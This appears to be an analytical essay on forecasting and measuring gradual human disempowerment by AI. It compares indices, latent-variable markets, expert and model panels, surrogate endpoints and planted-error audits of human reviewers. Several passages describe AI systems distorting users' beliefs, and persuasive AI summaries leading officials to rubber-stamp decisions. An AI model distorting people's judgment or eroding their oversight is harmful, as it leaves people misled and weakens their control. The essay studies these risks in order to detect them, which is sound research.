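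For now, the index is protected mainly because hardly anyone cares enough to attack it. Alexander would prefer a prediction market, where attackers would have to risk money and other traders could profit by correcting the price. Failing that, he wants some of the questions copied to Polymarket and Kalshi. Another check is to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of AI systems. For 2027–28, Bright Line Watch found a correlation of 0.88 between Metaculus' probabilities and the median of three AI forecasters, so a sudden gap between them across many questions would be suspicious. This check works less well for a period already under way. For 2025–26, the correlation was only 0.30, largely because the AI systems and the crowd disagreed about whether past events met the criteria.

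### When three signs are really one

An average also doesn't show whether the questions overlap, and no choice of weights can fix this. A single scandal at the Justice Department could turn several answers to Yes. The index would still count the events correctly, but a reader who treated each one as separate evidence about the state of democracy would become too alarmed.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a large loss of human influence at 20% and watches three indicators. Each has an 80% chance of being positive if the loss is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. All three turn out positive.

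| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the loss is real | Chance if it isn't | Probability of a loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive indicator | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Three independent positives | 51.2% | 2.7% | 83% |
| Three positives that copy one source | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Three positives with an even chance of copying | 65.6% | 16.4% | 50% |

"Independent" here means that if the analyst knew whether the loss was real, seeing one indicator wouldn't help her predict the others. Three positives then have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the loss is real and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it isn't. Weighting these by the starting probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.1024 and 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.0216, so the probability of a loss is 0.1024 ÷ (0.1024 + 0.0216), or 83%.

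But the three indicators might be a minister's speech, a newspaper report and an international ranking that all rely on the same survey. Then the second and third add no information, and the result is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.24) = 40%, the same as for one indicator. A plain average of the three answers would be 100% in both cases.

The last row is for an analyst who initially considers the two situations equally likely. Her estimate should reach only 50%, well below the midpoint between 40% and 83%. Copied indicators always agree, so three positives raise the chance that they share a source from 50% to 76%.

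Hickman recommends choosing questions that are as independent of each other as possible. This helps avoid duplicates, but indicators of the same hidden change should be somewhat correlated, or there would be no sign that they have anything in common. Ideally, that change would be the only reason they move together.

### Betting on something nobody can observe

The analyst's calculation used a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that she inferred from several indicators. tailcalled's *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would let traders bet on such a quantity. If y is the hidden quantity and x₁ to xₙ are indicators that will resolve in the ordinary way, the market assumes that

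P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(y) ∏ P(xᵢ | y) dy

For each value of y, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual indicators, which is valid only if the indicators are independent given y. It then averages these products over all values of y, weighting each by the probability of that value. When y has only two values, the integral becomes a sum of two terms, such as the 0.1024 + 0.0216 = 0.124 above.

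The assumption makes the problem manageable. A full description of how ten yes-or-no indicators might turn out together normally takes 1,023 separate probabilities. Under the assumption, a two-valued y reduces that to 21: one for y and two for each indicator.

Traders can bet on either part of the formula. Someone who thinks people are losing influence faster than the market implies can raise P(y) without having to guess which indicators will show it. Someone who knows one benefit agency well, but has no view on society as a whole, can bet on P(xᵢ | y). She might know that the agency's figures would look much the same whether or not y is true, and move its 80% and 30% closer together.

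Nobody needs to resolve y, because the market scores traders on how well they predicted the indicators. A trader's score is the logarithm of the market's probability for the actual results after her bet, minus the logarithm of that probability before her bet. Suppose she raises the market's probability of a large loss from 20% to 40%. This raises the probability of all three indicators being positive from 0.124 to 0.221, so if that happens, her score is ln(0.221 ÷ 0.124) = 0.58. It also lowers the probability of all three being negative from 0.276 to 0.209, so if that happens, her score is −0.28.

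The drawback is that the indicators alone determine what y measures. A market titled "loss of human influence" would work the same way without its title, because traders earn money by describing how the indicators move together. If the indicators all rise because offices are replacing paper forms with software, the market will measure that replacement. Traders could also reverse the scale, so that a high y meant more human influence, unless the organiser fixed the direction of one indicator.

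tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, since two can't show which of them is closer to the hidden quantity. In the simplest linear version, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their correlations with y. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore come from 0.8 and 0.5 or from 0.5 and 0.8. A third indicator adds two more correlations, which is enough to settle the matter.

The estimated links would be useful in themselves. One of tailcalled's examples is a set of four markets on when AI will surpass human programmers, judged by a benchmark, a contest, an expert's blog post and a fall in the number of software engineers. If the four are closely correlated, success on the benchmark is a warning that the other criteria may be met too. If they aren't, either the concept or the criteria are poor, and it would help to know whether the same is true of "human influence".

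### Why no platform has built one

A commenter who worked on Manifold doubted that such a simple model could improve on a few ordinary and conditional markets for something as complicated as a war, and expected most of the predictive power to come from people betting directly on the hidden quantity. tailcalled replied that this was intended, because the indicators are there to score opinions objectively about something that has no objective definition. This is a good answer for gradual disempowerment, where the main obstacle is the lack of a definition. The commenter also worried that traders couldn't easily sell a position before the indicators resolved, and that the market would be hard to present clearly.

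Another commenter, who had used latent variables in research, said that people argue most about whether the assumed structure is right. A platform that builds one structure into its market commits every trader to it. Analysts could instead collect ordinary forecasts on each indicator, fit several models afterwards and compare them. tailcalled said that how well this would work was an empirical question, but doubted it would, because cautious traders often stop betting before the price reaches their own estimate.

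Neither approach solves the problem of copying. If two indicators share a source, they aren't independent given y, and the market's estimate of the hidden quantity will partly reflect that source. Traders who notice can't correct this by changing P(y) or P(xᵢ | y), because the formula has no term for a link between two indicators. The organiser would have to remove one of the indicators or use a more complicated model.

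tailcalled built a working demonstration, discussed the idea with Metaculus staff, and offered free code and up to $10,000 to help a platform adopt it. None had done so when LessWrong users reviewed the proposal about two years later. One reviewer praised it but noted that even ordinary questions on Metaculus often attract only a few dozen forecasts, and these bets would take more effort. By then tailcalled was less enthusiastic too, having come to think that public debate needs better ways of tracing outcomes to their causes more than it needs better forecasts. Metaculus launched its indexes in January 2025 with weighted averages.

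## Letting a panel of people or models judge the outcome

An index or a hidden-variable market can only use indicators that somebody thought of in advance. The alternative is to keep the vague question, such as how much say elected officials have over what their governments do, and appoint a panel of people to answer it on the resolution date. Forecasters predict the panel's verdict.

With a panel, the question can be about the outcome that matters. If a benefit agency had an employee open every file for five seconds, the share of decisions without review would stay at zero, but a panel that talked to the staff would learn that nobody was reading the files. Judges can also weigh developments that nobody foresaw, such as ministers keeping their vetoes but seeing only proposals that an AI system has filtered. They can answer hypothetical questions too. No government will switch off an agency's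 software for a month to see whether the staff could still do the work, but people who know the agency could make a reasonable estimate.

### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a group of people who agree to settle questions that no published source can settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, refers to such a council in many of its questions. One is what share of GDP will go to salaries in various years up to 2100, according to the council's estimate.

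The compilers mark some questions as possibly unresolvable or too hard to resolve, including how long it will take to get from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. They admit that the line between these questions and resolvable ones is fairly arbitrary, since it depends on how much work somebody is willing to do. A council could estimate how much labour has been automated by comparing the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours they would later need to produce the same output. The compilers guess that 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated by this measure, because people now write their own emails instead of dictating letters.

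A council doesn't help with every question. Another question on the list is how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from the first AI training run ten times as large as GPT-4's. The compilers note that using a council here would somewhat defeat the point, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. Some questions about gradual disempowerment have the same problem. A panel in 2040 would know far more than today's forecasters about who makes decisions then, but perhaps little more about whether people could ever regain the influence they had lost.

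It also matters whether the judges have a stake in the answer. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains that on Manifold, the person who creates a market also resolves it and may trade in it. If the question is vague, that person could resolve it in favour of their own bet without clearly breaking a rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly uses panels as a fallback in LEAP, its long-running survey of AI experts. For example, if no credible source reports the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, the institute will consult at least three outside experts. Other questions include a small judgment in their resolution criteria. AI counts as having substantially helped to solve a famous mathematical problem only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

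Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025) relies on a much broader judgment. Bright Line Watch, which chose the questions for the Democracy Threat Index, has experts rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and forecasters predict the ratings for the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027. Anyone can look up the ratings, but they are opinions. The question had only four forecasters early on.

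The experts may also be biased in the same direction. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes expert forecasts of particular events, adjusted for excessive pessimism (a "pessimism calibration"). Analysts can check this adjustment against whether the events happen, but they have no outcome against which to check a rating of 60 out of 100.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

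One LEAP question depends entirely on a vote. In December 2030, the institute will ask panelists whether its slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matches what AI can do by then. In 2025, forecasters predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The average expert gave 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

When Murphy and colleagues first published these results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally used similar wording. But the 23% was a share of votes, which is different from a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

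The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid". In a footnote, it described this as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and in the main text it reported the answers as the probability that progress would be rapid. Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, spotted the mistake, and another user, titotal, worked through its consequences.

titotal's example is a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability for that verdict should be

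0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

Of that 36%, 21 points come from the panel being right and 15 from it being wrong. The two probabilities can differ even if the panel is unbiased. If it had a 10% chance of error in either direction, her answer should still be 28%, because rapid progress is less likely than not, so the panel has more chances to report it wrongly than to miss it.

If a forecaster has to predict the share of panelists who will choose an answer, her best prediction also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the penalty is the squared error, which titotal reports that LEAP uses, her best answer is the probability-weighted average, again 36%, even though she doesn't expect that share in either case. If the penalty were the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely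 of the two results.

It is hard to tell from the published average of 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If they all shared her view of the panel, the average would imply that they gave rapid progress a chance of only (0.23 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 4%. If they expected 10% of panelists to be wrong either way, it would imply 16%.

titotal doubts that many respondents did this kind of calculation. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities after all, and nobody knows how many.

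The institute corrected both documents, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, so the forecasts couldn't be scored without a vote. Ezra Karger of the institute added that even a panelist who would call any outcome rapid could still usefully predict what his peers will say. He also pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on this question.

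The argument about scoring is good, but Bob's example doesn't solve the problem of interpretation. titotal replied that a forecaster might give a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict because she trusted the panel and thought rapid progress was 50% likely, or because she thought the panelists would answer at random. titotal would ask for each person's own probability as well as forecasts about the panel, though only the forecasts about the panel could be scored.

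For gradual disempowerment, the most interesting result might be the gap between what forecasters expect to happen and what they expect the panel to say. If they saw a 30% chance that people would lose most of their influence by 2045, but only a 10% chance that a panel would say so, that would imply at least a 20% chance that the loss would happen without the judges noticing.

### Judges who adapt to the change

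Judges might well fail to notice gradual change because they live through it. Suppose human influence starts at 90 on some ideal scale and falls by two points a year. A judge compares the present with five years earlier, which she treats as 90. From the fifth year on, she always sees a drop of ten points and gives a rating of 80. After 20 years, influence is down to 50 but her rating is still 80, so a forecaster who predicted 80 would get a perfect score.

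Real panels change their minds too, and it can be hard to tell why. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040, superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice the experts' increase. They may have learned something about AI or changed their idea of what an impact comparable to electricity would look like.

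Over longer periods, new people will replace the judges. The same survey asked whether most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it would happen after 2065. Few of today's panelists will still be working then, and their successors may never have had a job without AI.

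The composition of a panel can also drift. The rules for the 2030 vote describe a panel with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and the institute will recruit a new panel in those proportions if the membership changes significantly. Among the 339 experts in the first three surveys, 22% were computer scientists and 20% economists. The difference may not matter much in 2030, since the different kinds of expert made similar forecasts, but a panel's judgement of who holds power could depend more on whom the organisers invite.

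Future judges may also rely on AI to gather evidence and draft their opinions. If 100 panelists consulted the same model, their votes could amount to little more than one opinion. This problem would be worst in futures where people rely heavily on AI, which are also the ones where an independent panel would matter most. Organisers could have some judges work without AI and compare the two groups' verdicts, though this would be less informative if few people could still do the work unaided.

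Writing standards down in advance can keep them from drifting. LEAP's scenarios refer to novels and songs that would meet the standards of 2025, and an ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional was in 2025 and costs no more than that professional's salary. To count as artificial general intelligence, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile employee of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Standards for influence could be just as concrete. For example, a panel could judge whether a minister who rejected an AI system's plan could get a workable alternative from her own staff within a month.

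But people can read the same description differently. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance that AI would reach even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, while others thought it already had. The question also has no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, so a vote for "slow" means only that this scenario is the closest of the three.

Another remedy is to have judges rate past years alongside the present. If the panel in the earlier example rated the first and twentieth years in one sitting, its members would have to apply a single standard to both, and the 40-point fall might become visible. They would still need good records of the earlier year, and younger judges might consider that year primitive rather than free.

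Organisers could check whether the judges' standards drift by asking each panel to rate the same written description of an imaginary country. If the 2030 panel gave that country 60 and the 2045 panel gave it 75, standards would have loosened by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the 2045 panel's other ratings would be a reasonable correction if the judges had become equally lenient about everything.

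### Markets that settle on later forecasts

Some economists and computer scientists would score forecasters against each other instead of using a final panel. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market.

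Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. The last few traders get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If a trader moves the probability from p to q and the final forecast is r, her payment is

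r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For example, a trader who raises the probability from 20% to 40% earns 0.20 if the final forecast is 50% and loses 0.09 if it is 20%.

Suppose a trader believes the right answer is 40%. Later traders will know things she doesn't, but if she had reason to expect their information to raise the forecast, she should already have raised her own. She therefore expects the final forecast, r, to be 40% on average. Because her payment is linear in r, only that average affects her expected payment, and reporting 40% maximizes that payment.

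However, later traders also see her forecast, so she could exaggerate it to pull theirs in the same direction, and she earns more from agreement when both forecasts are close to certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that she no longer has an incentive to exaggerate if enough traders with independent information come after her. Suppose each of them sees an indicator that is positive 80% of the time when a loss of influence is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. The limit on how far she can expect to shift the final forecast is then multiplied by √(0.8 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86 for each trader. It falls to 23% of its original value after ten traders and about 1% after thirty, but Manifold's market on administrative disempowerment had only five traders in total.

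The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each trader does best by being honest if everyone else is. If everyone repeated the opening forecast, nobody would improve on it or earn anything, which gives traders a reason to prefer honesty. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. For gradual disempowerment, this last condition requires a true answer that means the same thing to every trader. If one trader is thinking about jobs and another about elections, later forecasts can't stand in for that answer.

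*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that traders may care about the outcome and that their predictions may affect it. It describes the last trader as extremely powerful. Her fee is fixed, so she can't profit from lying, but she has no financial reason to work hard either. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, or giving the last places to people the organiser trusts. The second option would make a resolution council the final stage of the market.

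The few experiments have tested simpler versions, in which a contract pays a market price, usually the closing one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two of them. In Ahlstrom-Vij's 2020 experiment, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have realised that their market was unusual. In 2012, Slamka and colleagues tested three designs with 78 people. Two paid the closing price, and the third paid the average price weighted by trading volume. All three did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions none did better than guessing.

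Neither experiment closely resembles a question about society in 2045. An urn has a definite share of black balls, and each draw is evidence about it. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a different payout, decided by a random draw in which Yes wins with probability equal to the final price. It argues that participants would then share what they know and trade as if the truth would decide the outcome, but the argument is not fully formal.

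### Language models as question writers and judges

Panels of people are slow and expensive, which limits how many questions they can resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to both generate and resolve the questions. AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, proposed topics and turned them into 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Other agents then rejected any that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. This filtering and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions, with outcomes due by the end of 2025.

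Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 questions and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and co-authors estimate an error rate of 4.9%, plausibly between 1.6% and 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Careful checking took a person 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

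These are good results for questions about whether a regulator will approve a drug by December. The comparison with Metaculus makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the system's questions ran for less than three months and had passed a strict filter. When a question runs for several years, its source has more time to disappear. Outside forecasters who read a sample of 149 questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

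The errors also matter more for slow change than one would expect from the average. The system annulled only one of the three questions in the sample that needed it, and Gemini alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499. A judge that so rarely annuls questions is a poor choice for vague ones. The models also had trouble establishing that something had not happened when the news wouldn't have covered it. If an agency quietly stopped reviewing its software's decisions, there might be no article about it.

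Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Two copies of Gemini with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently instructed copy on 100 or more. The tiebreaker was used only when the copies disagreed, so it could not correct a mistake that all three made. Newer models will make fewer errors, but measuring an error rate for questions about human influence requires people to agree on the right answers first.

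One advantage of AI judges is that a copy saved in 2026 would not get used to gradual change, as people might. Organisers could give it the same instructions and new evidence every five years, then compare its ratings with a human panel's. If both started at 80 and the saved model's rating fell to 50 while the panel's stayed at 80, the panel might have adapted to the change, or the model might have misjudged institutions created after its training. The organisers would need people to investigate which had happened, ideally including some who remembered how things had worked before.

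## When a proxy tracks human influence and when it does not

Nearly all these methods depend at some point on published numbers, and the easiest to find measure how much people use AI. Supporters and critics of these methods disagree about whether such numbers track human influence at all.

The main objection, from the LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more control from uses that leave them with less. For example, everyone could have AI write all their code without losing power in any important sense. Many people would even welcome this, because AI would be doing a lot of valuable work for them.

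### Two companies with the same share of AI-written code

Imagine that AI writes 90% of the code at a payroll company and at a company that makes hospital booking software. The payroll engineers decide what each program should do, write the tests it has to pass, and can explain any part that goes wrong. They now finish projects they never had time for. The booking engineers are always late, so they accept whatever the AI produces. After two years, none of them can say why some patients wait longer than others, and they can change the rules only by asking the AI to do it and hoping it does so correctly. Someone could have correctly forecast that both companies would reach 90% without predicting this difference.

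Losing the ability to write code doesn't settle whether people have lost influence, either. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill without becoming less empowered. In the study's framework, a lost skill matters if people needed it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. The booking engineers have lost such a skill.

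*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly points out that people who delegate decisions may still have effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An inspector could check all three at the booking company by asking whether managers can overrule the software, whether they could replace it within a year, and who has the authority to change how the company uses it.

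Adoption figures still have some value. Low figures are more informative than high ones, because people can't hand much over to a system they hardly use. If AI writes 2% of a company's code, its engineers probably haven't lost control of the product to AI, although even that 2% could include the rules that decide which patients get treated first. For high figures, the LessWrong post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI in that job.

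### What medicine asks of a stand-in

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. A trial may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in heart rhythm, instead of waiting for deaths. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

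Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The surrogate was correlated with the outcome, and the drug improved the surrogate, but the drug also affected patients in a way the surrogate didn't measure.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for avoiding such mistakes. The surrogate has to capture any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Once researchers know how the surrogate has developed, learning which treatment a patient received should tell them nothing more about that patient's risk. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this into four criteria for an intervention Z, a surrogate S and a true endpoint T. Z must affect T, Z must affect S, T must depend on S, and T must be independent of Z given S:

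P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For gradual disempowerment, T is human influence and Z is whatever might reduce it, such as a new AI tool. For example, an imaginary agency uses the length of its officials' reviews as a proxy for how much control they have, then gives them AI-written summaries of each file.

| | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in a 5-minute review | 50% | 20% |
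| Errors caught in a 10-minute review | 70% | 40% |
| Share of reviews that last 10 minutes | 20% | 80% |
| Errors caught overall | 54% | 36% |

Longer reviews catch more errors with or without a summary, and the summaries lead to longer reviews. Yet officials catch a third fewer errors than before, so anyone who tracked only review time would wrongly conclude that they had gained control. Officials now spend much of each review reading a persuasive summary instead of the evidence. Prentice's condition fails because the summaries change how many errors officials catch even when reviews are the same length. A 10-minute review catches 70% of errors without a summary and 40% with one.

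A correlation measured today can't rule this out, because it reflects today's causes, and a question about 2040 has to remain valid even if tools that nobody has built yet are in use. A proxy can also work for one cause and fail for another, as the carotid paper notes of medical markers. If the share of adults in work falls by three points because firms replaced staff with AI, workers have probably lost bargaining power. If the same drop happens because people chose to retire earlier, employers may need the remaining workers more than before.

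Few real measures would pass Prentice's test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial designers, describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate satisfies several of the standard definitions.

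The SPIRIT guideline also describes a later approach that requires causal necessity, which means that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. An early warning needs this property most, because it would make a surrogate that hasn't changed reassuring. The share of an agency's decisions that no employee reviews doesn't have this property, because reviews can become a formality, so employees can lose influence while the share stays the same.

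Medical researchers can eventually check a proxy against deaths, but forecasters have no direct count of human influence to check theirs against. The best available substitute is to take a more direct measure in a few places and see whether the easier proxy tracks it. For example, an auditor could test reviewers at 30 agencies, some with AI summaries and some without. If 10-minute reviews caught about as many errors in both groups, review time would be a reasonable proxy elsewhere, at least until reviewers started using a new tool.

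### Planting errors for reviewers to find

The LessWrong post suggests one such direct measure of whether people are rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions, which is to send them some examples they ought to flag and see whether they do.

Two hypothetical agencies, one for pensions and one for licensing, have each automated 60% of their recommendations, and an employee approves every recommendation. An auditor slips 50 errors into each agency's queue. Reviewers catch 45 at the pensions agency and 5 at the licensing agency. No measure of adoption would show this difference, and neither would a count of decisions with a human signature.

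Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish these agencies. Allowing for chance, the true catch rates are plausibly 79–96% for pensions and 4–21% for licensing. If each AI system makes 60,000 recommendations a year and 2% are wrong, each makes 1,200 real errors a year. Assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, about 120 would get past the pensions reviewers and 1,080 past the licensing reviewers.

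The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because reviewers who rejected nine out of ten recommendations at random would also catch about 45 of the 50. The auditor should therefore also record how often reviewers reject sound recommendations.

A commenter on the post adds that planted examples will mostly resemble failures somebody already expects, and that oversight also fails for institutional reasons. Staff may not act on a problem for fear of liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly after they have correctly identified it. If the pensions reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors but their managers correct only 9 in time, the agency has effectively stopped 18%, which is much closer to the licensing agency's result than to 90%.

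Forecasters could predict what percentage of planted errors the licensing agency's reviewers will catch in 2030. Resolving this question would require an independent auditor, a rule for withdrawing each planted error before it harmed an applicant, and a fixed level of difficulty, since easier errors would raise the score even if the reviewers had not changed. Drawing the errors from a sealed collection written in 2026 would keep the difficulty constant. But the AI systems of 2030 may make different and subtler mistakes, so reviewers could do well on the old errors while missing the new ones. The auditor could use half old errors and half new ones and report the two results separately.

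Even a perfect score does not capture every kind of influence. Reviewers could catch every error in how the software applies the licensing rules and still have no say in what the rules are.

### Prediction, self-reports and formal power

The post also proposes testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. For example, it contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating than to making.

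At the licensing agency, an auditor could show officials 50 files and ask them to predict what the system will recommend for each. If the files are a random sample and the system approves 90% of applications, an official who always answers "approve" will be right about 90% of the time without understanding anything. With 25 approvals and 25 refusals, the same strategy scores 50%. Even then, a high score would show only that officials understand the system, not that they can change it.

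Asking people whether they feel disempowered is simpler, and *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on how well that might work. Claude users gave a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that the study flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where people had done something on the AI's advice that didn't fit their values, and many of these people said they regretted it. Self-reports therefore seem to capture losses that people notice but to miss some that they don't, or even to be more positive when those occur. These were ratings of single conversations, and a careful interview might do better.

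Formal measures of power don't depend on anyone's opinion. Roughly, they average how well someone could do across many possible goals if she always made the best available move. The post describes such measures as worth trying but gives a counterexample. If an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do, she would score high on such a measure but wouldn't be particularly empowered.

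A measure that assumes people make the best move overstates their influence when they don't know what each move does. Suppose the remote has ten unlabeled buttons, each producing a different outcome, and its owner presses one. The measure gives her 100%, because some button produces whatever she wants, but her actual chance of pressing that button is 10%. If five of the buttons have labels, she always succeeds when she wants one of those five outcomes and succeeds one time in five otherwise, for an average of 60%. A good measure would give 10% in the first case and 60% in the second, so whoever applies it has to find out what she knows. Moon and Boudreaux's count of decisive coalitions has the same problem, because three people can hold a majority on a committee without understanding what they are voting for.

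Another commenter compares a piano with a programming language for sound waves. The language can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower a composer the way a piano does. A measure that only counted possible outcomes would rank the language higher.

### What a study of conversations can show about society

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment directly, though only at the level of the individual. Claude models rated consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily.

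The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. The study found signs of actual distortion of reality, such as a person acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. It treats its figures for actual harm as probable minimums, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

The results support the objection to adoption figures. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, but the study flagged moderate or severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1% of them. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, a much smaller category. An index that measured disempowerment by the amount of AI use would have wrongly ranked software development higher. But the study assessed distorted beliefs and delegated personal judgments and decisions, which are naturally rarer when someone is fixing a program.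 It could not detect whether engineers were losing their say over what their companies build.

A forecasting question about the trend in these rates could mislead, because the rates can change when only the mix of rated conversations has changed. In the study, the proportion of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers could not establish why. One possibility is that better models give people fewer basic failures to complain about. If 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 of the others are complaints that disappear when the model improves, the worrying share rises from 4% to 6.7%, even though the number of worrying conversations is still 40. A shift towards the riskiest subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects, but the kind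 of person who leaves ratings may have changed too.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, especially since a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which puts it in the flagged group. The researchers have published their instructions to the rating model, and other companies could use them to produce comparable figures. A long-running series would also need to keep the same rating model, or at least re-rate old conversations whenever the model changed.

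The study acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual disempowerment it measures. For example, a government could automate its tax office without any citizen having a misleading conversation with an AI. The study also suggests that the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI has distorted the judgment of the people in those teams, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values. Consumer chats can't test this hypothesis because it is about the economy.

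More recent data have the same gap. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and another 250,000 from its programming tool, Claude Code, for METR. It excluded Team and Enterprise accounts and all API use. A bank or ministry that handed its decisions over to Claude would probably do so through one of these excluded channels.

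### When the numbers and the experts disagree

Political scientists have had a version of this argument about democracy. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng 2024) compares two kinds of evidence on whether the world has become less democratic. The first is ratings from Freedom House and from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country. These ratings had declined modestly over about a decade. The second is facts on which qualified experts should agree, such as who won an election.

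Those facts showed hardly any decline. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer had been murdered. In 2020, Little and Meng's combined index was close to its highest level ever.

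They offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the experts' standards changed. A change in the average rating equals the real change plus any change in the experts' shared bias, which adding more experts won't remove. V-Dem adjusts for experts who are generally harsh or lenient but assumes that their standards stay constant over time. If the experts all read more alarming news each year, their ratings could fall while democracy stayed the same. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, is sympathetic to this explanation, because heavy media coverage of a danger makes it come to mind more easily. But it remains a hypothesis, and researchers who looked for signs of such bias among experts on American democracy did not find them.

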